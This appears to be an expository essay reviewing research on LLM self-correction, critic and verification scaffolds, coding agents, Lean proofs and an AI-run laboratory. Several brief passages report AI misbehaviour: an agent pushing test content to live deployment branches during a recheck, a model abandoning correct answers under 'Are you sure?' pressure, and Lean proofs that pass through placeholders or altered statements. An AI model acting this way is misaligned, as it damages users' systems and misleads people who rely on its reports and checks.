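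The equation also separates the effect of feedback from the effect of selection. Suppose the model ignores its earlier answer and starts again, with probability *p* of being right on a given task. Then *r* = *p* and *d* = 1 − *p*, the limit is *p*, and revising without a check gains nothing. With a perfect check, the model's performance is the same as under repeated sampling. Information about the error helps further only if it raises *r* above *p*.

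False accepts also limit how much revision can help. Suppose the check passes every right answer and a quarter of wrong ones, including wrong revisions, and the scaffold stops once an answer passes. From the 60% start in the table, success reaches 72% after three rounds and cannot exceed 75%, because the scaffold never revises wrong answers that pass the check.

### The early evidence against self-correction

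*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) raised an influential objection to the hope that a model could improve its reasoning by criticizing itself. Models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes got worse. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 grade-school word problems correctly, but only 183 after reviewing its answers once. As Reitich notes, the model had only nine wrong answers to correct, so it must have changed between eight and 17 right answers to wrong ones. When Huang and colleagues let it revise only its wrong answers, it corrected four of the nine and reached 195.

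*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no earlier work that showed prompted models successfully correcting themselves on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training for it, and on some tasks whose structure made it unusually easy. Stechly and colleagues found that models often did worse when they verified their own answers than with ordinary prompting.

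*MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, shows why asking a model to look again can fail. Five models that answered without extended reasoning made 342 answers worse by revising them and 233 better. In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found fault with a sound solution. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had most often repeated it. Checking a solution in this field often takes nearly as much knowledge as producing one, so a model that lacks the knowledge to solve a problem probably can't recognize a wrong solution either.

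### What newer models have changed

The general claim no longer holds for newer models, but it is still true in many cases. Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested one round of unaided revision on 29 open-weight models, some of them trained for reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 model-benchmark pairs. This included 20 of 28 pairs on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, but only 10 of 28 on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests causal reasoning.

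One reasoning model in that study, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fit the equation almost exactly. On both GSM8K and Corr2Cause, it corrected about 27% of its wrong answers and changed about 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy on Corr2Cause rose 7.3 points from 64%. On GSM8K, it started at 92% and ended slightly lower, because it corrected 27 answers but got 31 wrong that had been right. Many of its reasoning traces on GSM8K reached a length limit, so the rates might differ with a higher limit.

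Without an outside check, a scaffold can try to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help. Tianzhu Zhang trained classifiers to do this, using signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising cut accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising selectively raised it to 86%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, always revising raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, but revising selectively left it at 56% because the classifier blocked the useful revisions. These results are exploratory because the classifiers' test data may not have been fully separate from the data used to tune them.

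*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest link to verifiability. It tested five models by asking them to review their answers without tools or outside feedback. One task was SAT, where the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Finding such values is hard, but the model can check them by substituting them into the formula. After review, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

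On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about one percentage point. The model produced many corrections but could not distinguish them from new mistakes.

Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate the subtasks of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, for verifiability. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision. Ratings of how much reasoning a subtask required had a correlation of 0.54, so verifiability was not the only property that mattered. Although both sets of ratings came from models, the study still supports the thesis even without a mechanical check, because the model can reliably check its own work on some tasks.

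Stronger models may have less to gain from a second look because they make some corrections before they answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models on school-level problems. In 55 to 78% of cases, the models gave the right final answer without correcting the error in their written reasoning. They explicitly corrected it less than 6% of the time.

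The errors that stronger models still make may also be harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Yin Li (2025) found that calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model. Over three rounds, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors and the DeepSeek model corrected 20%. The study compared only three models, none of them current.

Newer models can also yield to pressure. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned four of its 20 right answers when asked "Are you sure?" The sample is small, but some other models in the test abandoned none.

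### Feedback that comes from outside

With an outside check, models keep right answers more reliably than they fix wrong ones. *CCTU* (2026) tests whether models can use tools while obeying complicated constraints, and gives them detailed feedback on violations. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors. No other model reached 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%.

In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026), GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised failing programs up to ten times. The first revision produced 53% of the total improvement. For 38 to 49% of the programs that no revision fixed, depending on how much of the history the models could see, they wrote the same wrong program all ten times. Showing them the full history did not raise the recovery rate, and on the harder problems it lowered it. The illustrative model assumes a constant repair rate, which is too optimistic for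 long loops because the easy repairs come first.

The same study found that a failing program was 36 times more likely to pass after revision if at least one other first attempt at the task had passed. Revision mostly worked on tasks that repeated sampling could also have solved. It may still solve them in fewer attempts, but this is poor evidence that feedback lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

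Extra information can also do harm. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the model also received material written by a different model, it broke 100. A scaffold that ran the tests first and revised only the failures would have left all 357 unchanged.

### Seventeen ways to check an agent's work

A separate critic might catch some of the mistakes that models miss in their own work. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), models can correct an error when a prompt attributes it to a user or a tool, but systematically fail to correct the same error in their own output. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B correctly judged its own flawed reasoning 17% of the time and another model's 44% of the time.

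Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in working agents in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. They compared 17 checking designs against a baseline scaffold that already let the agent run code. Seven recent coding models from Chinese developers, including Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K2.7-Code, attempted selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified three times each. On Terminal-Bench, after turns in which they edited files, the baseline agents ran a recognizable check before the next edit only 6 to 14% of the time.

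Two of the designs told the agent at the start to run and inspect its work, and three reminded it during the task. Eight reopened the work when the agent tried to finish, either by asking the agent to check again or by rejecting the work. The remaining four used a separate critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less to run than six of the seven coding models. The critic started with a fresh context, read the task, ran its own tests in the agent's workspace and sent its findings back, but could not edit the work.

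The table gives the average change in percentage points across the seven models. VisualBench, a set of visual tasks, uses human preferences instead of a pass rate and covers only one design from each of the first three rows.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | VisualBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | −3.2 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | −3.2 |
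| Reopening finished work | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | +2.7 |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | +13.2 to +23.8 |

The critic raised total cost by 13 to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified. Outright rejection raised total cost by 48 to 76%, because the agent kept working without knowing what to look for.

One Terminal-Bench task shows the difference between a bare rejection and a specific finding. The agent had to write a pattern that extracts dates from log lines containing an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5's pattern missed any date that came before the address. In one run, the scaffold rejected the work as incomplete without giving a reason. The agent ran 26 more tests, all of which passed, before it tried a line with the date first and found the fault. In another run, the critic tested such a line and reported that the pattern had missed the date because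 the date came before the address. Both runs ended with a correct pattern, while the baseline run failed.

Further checking can also spoil the work. When asked to recheck a web deployment, Kimi-K2.7-Code pushed test content to the live branches, left it there and failed the task. Finding a fault doesn't help either if the model has no time to fix it. In another task, the critic correctly reported that jobs did not clean up after being cancelled, but GLM-5.2 reached its 45-minute limit before finishing a fix.

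On SWE-bench Verified, the critic's lead over self-checking depends on one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained 14 to 21 points from the critic, far more than any other model did on average. Without Kimi, the four critic designs average gains of 1.9 to 4.8 points, while the best of the outright rejections averages 6.7. The critic is still the less expensive option. On Terminal-Bench, its lead is spread across more models. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks partly for their room for improvement, so the gains may not carry over to either benchmark as a whole.

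More review helped, with diminishing returns. With one critic design, accuracy on Terminal-Bench was 62.7% after one round of review, 65.6% after two, and 66.1% after four. Four critics reviewing independently in a single round reached 65.8% at a lower total cost than four rounds, because the agent received all the findings together and revised only once. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

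### Gains on work that people judge

VisualBench has 18 tasks, such as a playable brick-breaking game, an animated concert poster and a configurable 3D lamp. Raters from a company's in-house data team compared the artifact made with a checking design against the baseline artifact on function and appearance, without knowing which was which. The figures in the table are net preferences, the share of comparisons the design won minus the share it lost.

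The four critic designs produced average gains of 13 to 24 points, which count against the strict form of the thesis that scaffolds add little when people judge the result. Much of this gain comes from Qwen3.8-Max, which had net preferences of 71 to 92 points under these designs. Numbers that high suggest the critic was fixing broken artifacts more than improving good ones. Across the other six models, the average gain is about 4 to 13 points. That is still better than any of the self-checking designs, and the two designs in which the critic saw only the task and the agent's changes came out ahead for all seven models.

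These artifacts are also much easier to check than the use of human judges implies. A critic can open the game, move the paddle and see whether the ball bounces. For the spreadsheet task, raters must enter 5 in one cell and confirm that formulas in two others show 10 and 11, a test that an agent could run in seconds. For most of the tasks, the raters' instructions begin with checking whether the requested thing is there at all. A critic can confirm that the poster contains the band's name, even though how good it looks is a matter of taste. Requiring the critic to look at the rendered result raised the net preference from 21.2 to 23.8 points when the critic otherwise saw only the agent's changes, and from 13.2 to 21.6 when it also saw the full record of the agent's work.

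VisualBench therefore refutes the version of the thesis that sorts tasks by who gives the final score. It only complicates the version that sorts them by the checks an agent can use while working, because the self-checking agents could run and inspect the same artifacts, and were urged to in their prompts, yet gained almost nothing. With the task and the available checks held fixed, the average result ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 24, depending largely on whether a separate critic did the checking.

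## Programs and formal proofs: gains where a machine can check the work

Software has some of the best checks of any field, yet several recent studies find that a model scores about the same in one coding scaffold as in another. That looks like trouble for the thesis, but these studies measure only part of the scaffold gain. For a given model, let *bare* be a single answer with nothing run, *loop* a minimal scaffold in which the model can run commands and read the output, and *rich* an elaborate scaffold. Then

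score(*rich*) − score(*bare*) = [score(*loop*) − score(*bare*)] + [score(*rich*) − score(*loop*)].

The thesis is mainly about the first bracket, the gain from being able to execute and check at all. Most comparisons of coding agents measure the second bracket, which can be close to zero even when the first is large. Benchmarks built on code repositories rarely report the first bracket, because a bare model can't open the files it has to fix. The first bracket is easier to measure with formal proofs, because a model can write a whole proof from the statement alone.

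### Coding scaffolds compared

The choice of scaffold seems to have mattered more in 2024 than it did for later models. In the SWE-bench Verified results that Guo and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of issues with the weakest scaffold and 53.6% with the strongest. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

Both ranges are misleading. The 33.6% comes from a run in June 2024, months before the October version of the model that at least some of the other entries used. Without that run, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%. The later range mixes two models, since Opus 4 scored 73.2% and Opus 4.5 scored 77.6%. A fairer comparison, from the same collection, is between a richer scaffold and the minimal mini-SWE-agent running the same model. In the first three rows, the richer scaffold is SWE-agent with extra tools, and in the last row it is OpenHands.

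| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Richer scaffold | Difference in points | Difference as a share of unsolved issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 | 3% |

The difference shrinks with each model, but the last column suggests that much of the early decline occurred because better models left fewer issues to fix. Only Opus 4.5 clearly departs from the pattern, and its mini-SWE-agent score came from a run with extended thinking. With medium reasoning it solved 74.4%, which would make the difference 3.2 points.

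*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. The team repaired a benchmark of long software tasks and ran three open-weight models on all 642 of them in three scaffolds. One was mini-SWE-agent, and the other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
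| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solved its task. The model explained 2.7% and the task 32%, and most of the rest was variation from run to run. The 0.3% understates the scaffold's effect, because the scaffolds' scores, averaged over the three models, differ by 3 points, compared with almost 9 points between the best and worst models. Most of those 3 points come from Inkling, which did much worse in Pi. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for one scaffold to do better than another.

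In February 2026, METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, asked whether AI companies' own coding products beat its plain scaffolds. It compared Claude Code with a ReAct loop, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which, before every step, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

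Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. The comparison may slightly favor METR's scaffolds, because preliminary measurements suggested that each model was already using the better of METR's two. Claude Code and Codex are also mostly used by people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, even though no user was present.

Scaffolds differ much more in token use than in accuracy. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at ICML 2026, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40, while pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. Eight points is four of the 50 tasks, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy. Dan and colleagues, with many more tasks, also found a difference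 for one model, Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent at nearly the same accuracy.

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code did no better than mini-SWE-agent on *SWE-Serve*, a set of 53 tasks on software that serves AI models to users. *SWE-Serve* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 75.5% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% in Codex, while Claude Opus 5 solved 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Claude Code.

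### Larger gaps on the command line

Scores on some coding benchmarks still differ widely between scaffolds. Guo and colleagues found a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, among 20 models with leaderboard results in at least three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness.

The gap between the best and worst scaffolds exaggerates how much a typical choice of scaffold matters, because it grows as people try more scaffolds. The teams on a leaderboard also use different prompts and budgets. Meta-Harness automatically rewrites a scaffold in response to its results, but *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) points out that it improves the scaffold on the same tasks that later score it, so its gains don't come from a fair comparison.

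Still, it would be hard to dismiss all of the evidence. *Claw-SWE-Bench* itself ran seven scaffolds with each of three models under one protocol and found substantial differences. Hermes Agent scored highest with all three models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified when it moved from SWE-agent to the scaffold of its developer, xAI. Li and colleagues found the 27-point gap described earlier, for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.

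*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites results from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, where scores span 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. A larger group will usually have a wider range, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Why good checks can go with small differences

All of these coding scaffolds let the model run code, so a small difference between two of them is almost no guide to how much worse the model would do if it couldn't. Dan and colleagues' records of what the agents did are better evidence. With the scaffold, programming language and length of the run held constant, agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. Doubling the odds would raise a 90% chance of success to about 95%. The relationship may not be causal, since an agent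 that is lost or short of time may never reach a final test.

The same records suggest that a model's checking habits carry over from one scaffold to another. Depending on the scaffold, GLM-5.3 spent 30 to 58% of its time testing, building and running automatic code checks, and Kimi K3 spent 30 to 42%. Inkling spent 42 to 51% of its time reading and searching, and was the only one of the three whose accuracy depended much on the scaffold. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if a scaffold matters less for a model that already checks its own work.

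### Chip designs, with and without something to run

Chip design has compilers and simulators too, but there is less public material for models to learn from. In *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification*, Seyoum and Mittur (2026) used a language model to rewrite a scaffold repeatedly, based on how earlier versions had performed. GLM-5.2 solved 61 of 142 tasks in writing or repairing hardware designs with the resulting scaffold, compared with 45 with a baseline that already had a verification loop. The agent could compile and simulate its designs but never saw the result of the final functional test.

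The two scaffolds differ by 11 points even though both had checks, so the second bracket is not close to zero in this field. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the search for better scaffolds could use the scores of finished runs.

Seyoum and Mittur also tried the method on 12 debugging problems from NVIDIA, where both worked. The agent had to name the function that had caused a failure. It could read the code but not change it, and it had no test that could confirm a diagnosis. Kimi K3 made five attempts at each problem, and correct attempts rose from 17 of 60 to 20 or 21 with the rewritten scaffolds. Completed attempts rose much more, from 34 to 58 or 60. The share of completed attempts that were correct fell from half to about a third, so the new scaffolds mostly helped the agent finish.

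The contrast fits the thesis only loosely. The gains were 11 points with checks and 5 to 7 without, and the two experiments used different models, tasks and scaffolds. In related experiments, letting the language model that rewrote the scaffold consult hardware documentation did not help either, and the best scaffold still solved four of the 12 problems.

### When agents have to write the check

Many programming tasks come without tests, so the agent has to write its own. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this. An agent received a task and its starting files, but no tests or reference solution, and wrote a program to judge other agents' attempts. The researchers then scored how well the program's verdicts agreed with those of the benchmark's official tests, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They counted a missing verdict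 as a wrong one.

Veritas is a scaffold built for this job. It gives the agent an exact description of the evidence available to the check, a library of rules for fields such as banking, and nine principles for writing checks. The table compares it with seven ordinary scaffolds, all using GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Seven ordinary scaffolds | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service with a database) | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 |
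| SWE-bench Verified | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 |

The ranges are wide, so the choice of scaffold matters a good deal when the agent has to build the check. On Terminal-Bench, many of the low scores came from agents that never delivered a working check. The pi scaffold left 67 of 189 attempts without a verdict, although the verdicts it delivered were the most accurate of any scaffold's.

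The checks that agents did deliver erred mainly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. If a check requires the wrong output, it will reject every correct attempt, so extra attempts can't make up for the error.

Some checks were too lenient. In one scientific task, the program had to locate damage on a plate. An ordinary scaffold's check tested only the form of the output, so it accepted a dummy program that always returned the center of the plate. Veritas's check placed damage at known points, and the dummy program failed it.

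More information made the checks worse when the agent had no principles for using it. Without the nine principles, agreement on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, because the agent added requirements that correct attempts did not meet. The advantage of Veritas also depends on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex did better than Veritas on all three execution-scored benchmarks with enough results. Most of the attempts in the study were artificial, such as a reference solution with one line removed, and real mistakes may be harder to catch.

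### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions and from results that Lean has already checked. This check is far more reliable than a test suite, which tries only some inputs, because a Lean proof covers every case of the statement.

A Lean file can compile without containing a complete proof of the original theorem. Its author may have left a placeholder for an unfinished step, added an assumption, or changed the theorem. Tools such as SafeVerify therefore compare the finished proof with the original statement and reject placeholders and added assumptions.

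A proof checker cannot confirm that the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula with a minus sign can easily mean something unintended. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) found several faulty statements in a public collection of formal conjectures when their agent refuted them with short proofs. One was a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional spaces, that lacked a hypothesis.

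Lean's false accept rate is practically zero for the formal statement. For the theorem people care about, the rate depends on how often the formal statement misstates that theorem, and more proof attempts don't reduce that risk. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* that faulty statements can lead to misplaced confidence even when Lean has worked correctly.

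### Proofs with and without feedback from Lean

In the studies below, a proof counted only if Lean accepted it, so even the agents without feedback had a nearly perfect way to choose among their attempts. The difference between the columns is how much the model gained from seeing Lean's output and trying again.

| Study | Model | Problems | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
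| Requena and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | PutnamBench | about 5% | 54.7% |
| Acharya and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5 | miniF2F | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| Acharya and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | miniF2F | 61.1% | 82.8% |
| *OProver* | OProver-8B | miniF2F | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| *OProver* | OProver-8B | ProofNet | 22.4% | 31.9% |
| *OProver* | OProver-8B | PutnamBench | 5.7% | 9.0% |

PutnamBench consists of problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. Requena and colleagues first had four models write complete proofs without feedback. Each model solved about 5% of a 100-problem sample, even with 20 attempts per problem. The researchers then put the models in a simple loop that returned error messages from the proof checker Lean, kept notes on earlier attempts and searched Lean's library. In this loop, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 54.7% of the full benchmark.

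The two figures aren't fully comparable because the loop ran for up to 50 rounds and the model had a larger thinking budget. But the gap is too wide for these differences to be the main reason, and extra attempts without feedback barely helped. When Requena and colleagues added the parts one at a time, feedback produced the largest gain, followed by the notes and then the search tools.

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Lean system unrelated to the Veritas above, measures the gain from choosing among attempts separately from the gain from feedback. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 55.7% with one attempt and 71.7% with five. For the problems still unsolved, the system showed the model Lean's error messages and let it continue from the steps Lean had accepted, which raised the total to 86.9%. Choosing among attempts therefore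 added about 16 percentage points, and feedback added about 15. For GPT-6 Luna, the corresponding gains were 13 and 22 points.

A larger budget doesn't explain the second gain, because another method that made six further rounds of attempts without showing the model Lean's output added only 1 to 2 points. Acharya and colleagues' system proved four or five fewer of the 244 theorems when they hid the error messages but kept everything else, and eight to 13 fewer when they stopped it after one round of feedback. Some of the gain didn't require a language model, since fixed automatic routines completed 10 of Haiku's rejected proofs and 17 of Luna's, usually by repairing one faulty step.

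*OProver* (2026) trained a model specifically to revise proofs in response to Lean's messages. Without those messages, its scores fell by 3 to 10 points at 32 attempts per problem. PutnamBench had the smallest drop in points but the largest relative drop, with the model solving over a third fewer problems.

*Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) reports a similar result from research mathematics, where agents tightened known numerical bounds and proved the improvements in Lean. For one constant, the best of many independent samples improved the bound 14-fold, and a basic loop with Lean's feedback improved it 250-fold. For a second constant, the basic loop made only a tiny improvement even with three times the budget, while a fuller scaffold found a new criterion in a single iteration.

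These gains are larger than those in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, where revision mostly led to correct programs that repeated sampling could have produced anyway. One likely reason is that Lean confirms the steps that work and lists what remains to be proved, so an agent can build a long proof piece by piece. In the VERITAS experiments, the proofs that Haiku found by sampling had a median length of three lines, compared with 13 for those it found with feedback.

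Better feedback can help an agent recover from errors without reducing how often it makes them. *ShannonProver* (2026), a system for proofs in cryptography, gave its agent a detailed account of the state of the proof. The agent made errors about as often as before, but spent much less of its budget recovering from them.

### Proof scaffolds that differ a great deal

How much a model gains from access to Lean depends on how the scaffold uses it. Moalla and colleagues compared their own simple loop, h1, with an older one by Requena and colleagues. With Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 PutnamBench problems and the older loop solved 18. The older loop has the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback, whereas in h1 the model edits a file in small steps and sees Lean's response to each edit.

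Some of the gap came from bad imports. In the older loop, 42% of failed compilations stopped because the model tried to import a library file that did not exist. This can't happen in h1, which loads the library in advance.

Moalla and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of a PhD qualifying exam. It solved 63 in Claude Code as supplied, 73 in Claude Code with h1's prompt and Lean tools, and 83 in h1. The last 10-point gain came as much from repeated attempts as from checking. In Claude Code, the model can stop after a rejection or before submitting its proof to the final validator, while h1 starts another round until the proof passes or the money runs out.

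Tools that supply information helped too. Without tools for searching the library, testing fragments and inspecting definitions, h1 solved 49 PutnamBench problems instead of 69. Adding back any one of the search tools, or the fragment tester, recovered most of that loss, so it is hard to credit the gain to checking alone.

More elaborate workflows added little once the simple loop was efficient. Goedel-Architect breaks a theorem into smaller results and assigns them to separate agents. With the same model, it solved 597 of 672 PutnamBench problems in four attempts at about $1.47 per problem, while h1 solved 598 in one run at about $1.08 per problem. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it proved eight statements that the collection of formal conjectures listed as open.

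### How much training has absorbed

Differences between scaffolds could shrink because training has taught models to do what scaffolds once made them do. Guo and colleagues describe developers training models in interactive environments to plan, use tools, verify their work and recover from errors. The training data in *OProver*, for instance, include 280,000 repair examples, each pairing a failed proof and Lean's response with the next attempt.

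The pattern across models broadly fits this explanation. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that richer scaffolds gained less over mini-SWE-agent as models improved, both on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and in controlled runs on 300 harder tasks. The trend was not perfectly smooth, possibly because the weakest models could not use a complex scaffold. In formal proofs, the specialized workflow MerLean solved one more problem than h1 when both used Claude Opus 4.7. With Opus 4.8, h1 solved three more problems than MerLean had with Opus 4.7, though MerLean would probably have improved with the newer model too.

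Training might have this effect in two ways. A model could learn to get things right without a check, or it could learn to use a check so well that any scaffold with a terminal is enough. If the first were the main reason, better models would gain less from checking their work. Requena and colleagues found the opposite. Their four models did about equally badly alone, and the stronger ones gained more from the loop. In the VERITAS experiments, the weaker model gained more points, but it also had more problems left to solve. With feedback, Haiku solved 54% of the problems it had not solved by sampling, and Luna solved 56%.

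There is also some evidence that more careful thought can replace some of the checking. In h1, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of 100 PutnamBench problems with low reasoning effort, at $20.63 each, and 99 with high effort, at $5.34 each. With high effort, it also needed far fewer compilations.

None of these studies isolates the effect of training on agent tasks, because newer models are also better in general, leave fewer tasks unsolved, and may have seen the public repositories in a benchmark. A direct test would run the same model before and after that training, in both a minimal and a rich scaffold.

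Training also hasn't removed the large differences on Terminal-Bench 4. In the Veritas study, generated checks agreed with the official tests less on Terminal-Bench 4 than on the other three execution-scored benchmarks. Learning to use a check may help less on tasks where the agent has to build one first.

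## Laboratory and physical work: slow, costly and noisy checks

A laboratory test can take days and uses up materials every time, so an agent that depends on one gets far fewer chances to learn from a result than a coding agent does. The number of rounds an agent can complete is

rounds = min(budget / cost per round, time / duration per round),

rounded down to a whole number. In 30 days, a two-minute software cycle allows 21,600 rounds and a three-day assay allows 10. If each assay round costs $5,000 and the budget is $20,000, the money runs out first and the agent gets four.

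Laboratories partly make up for this by testing many candidates at once, typically in plastic plates with 96 or 384 small wells. Suppose 1% of candidates work, independently of one another. Testing one candidate per round for ten rounds gives a 10% chance of finding one that works, while a single round with a full 96-well plate gives a 62% chance.

Testing more candidates per round greatly helps a scaffold that selects among attempts, but helps one that revises them much less. Ten plates, run one per round, hold 960 candidates but let the agent revise a design in response to results only nine times. If a process has twenty faults and each becomes visible only after the previous one is fixed, ten rounds are too few, however many wells each plate has.

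### Six rounds of protein production

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, has a laboratory in Boston where robots run experiments submitted as computer files. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to this laboratory to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper, a method that produces proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures, and the robots prepared them and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each one made. GPT-5 then used the measurements to design the next batch.

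After six rounds, the best mixture made protein at $422 per gram, 40% below the $698 of the best published recipe, and yielded 27% more protein per liter. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, so each round averaged nearly 5,000 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a higher count of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates.

The six rounds took six months, although a reaction needs only about 20 hours to incubate. During that time, Ginkgo's staff also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had requested, reformulated stock solutions, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. The duration in the formula therefore has to cover the whole round, and a faster assay would probably have saved little time. A program did one fast check before any experiment ran, confirming that the robots could physically carry out GPT-5's design, so impossible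 designs didn't use up plates.

It is hard to tell how much the loop added to what GPT-5 already knew. In the first round, GPT-5 had no results or example recipes, so that round is the closest to a baseline for the model alone. The cost per gram fell in every later round. But before the fourth round, GPT-5 gained web access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the best published recipe, and the staff switched to the improved DNA and extract. Any of these changes could have caused the drop that followed.

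Smith and colleagues compare their results with the earlier rounds and with the published recipe, but neither comparison isolates the effect of feedback. Isolating it would take a parallel run with the same materials and number of wells, in which GPT-5 never saw the results. The 40% is also an uncertain measure of how much better the new recipe is, because the figure for the published recipe comes from another laboratory's report, and Smith and colleagues priced their own improved extract at that laboratory's rates.

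### What noise costs

Early in the first round, wells with identical contents gave very different readings, with a standard deviation of more than 40% of the average. Smith and colleagues put each mixture in four wells and averaged the readings. This halves the error, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. Half of a 40% error is still too large to rank similar mixtures reliably. If the errors follow a bell curve, a mixture that is 10% better than another will look worse about 36% of the time.

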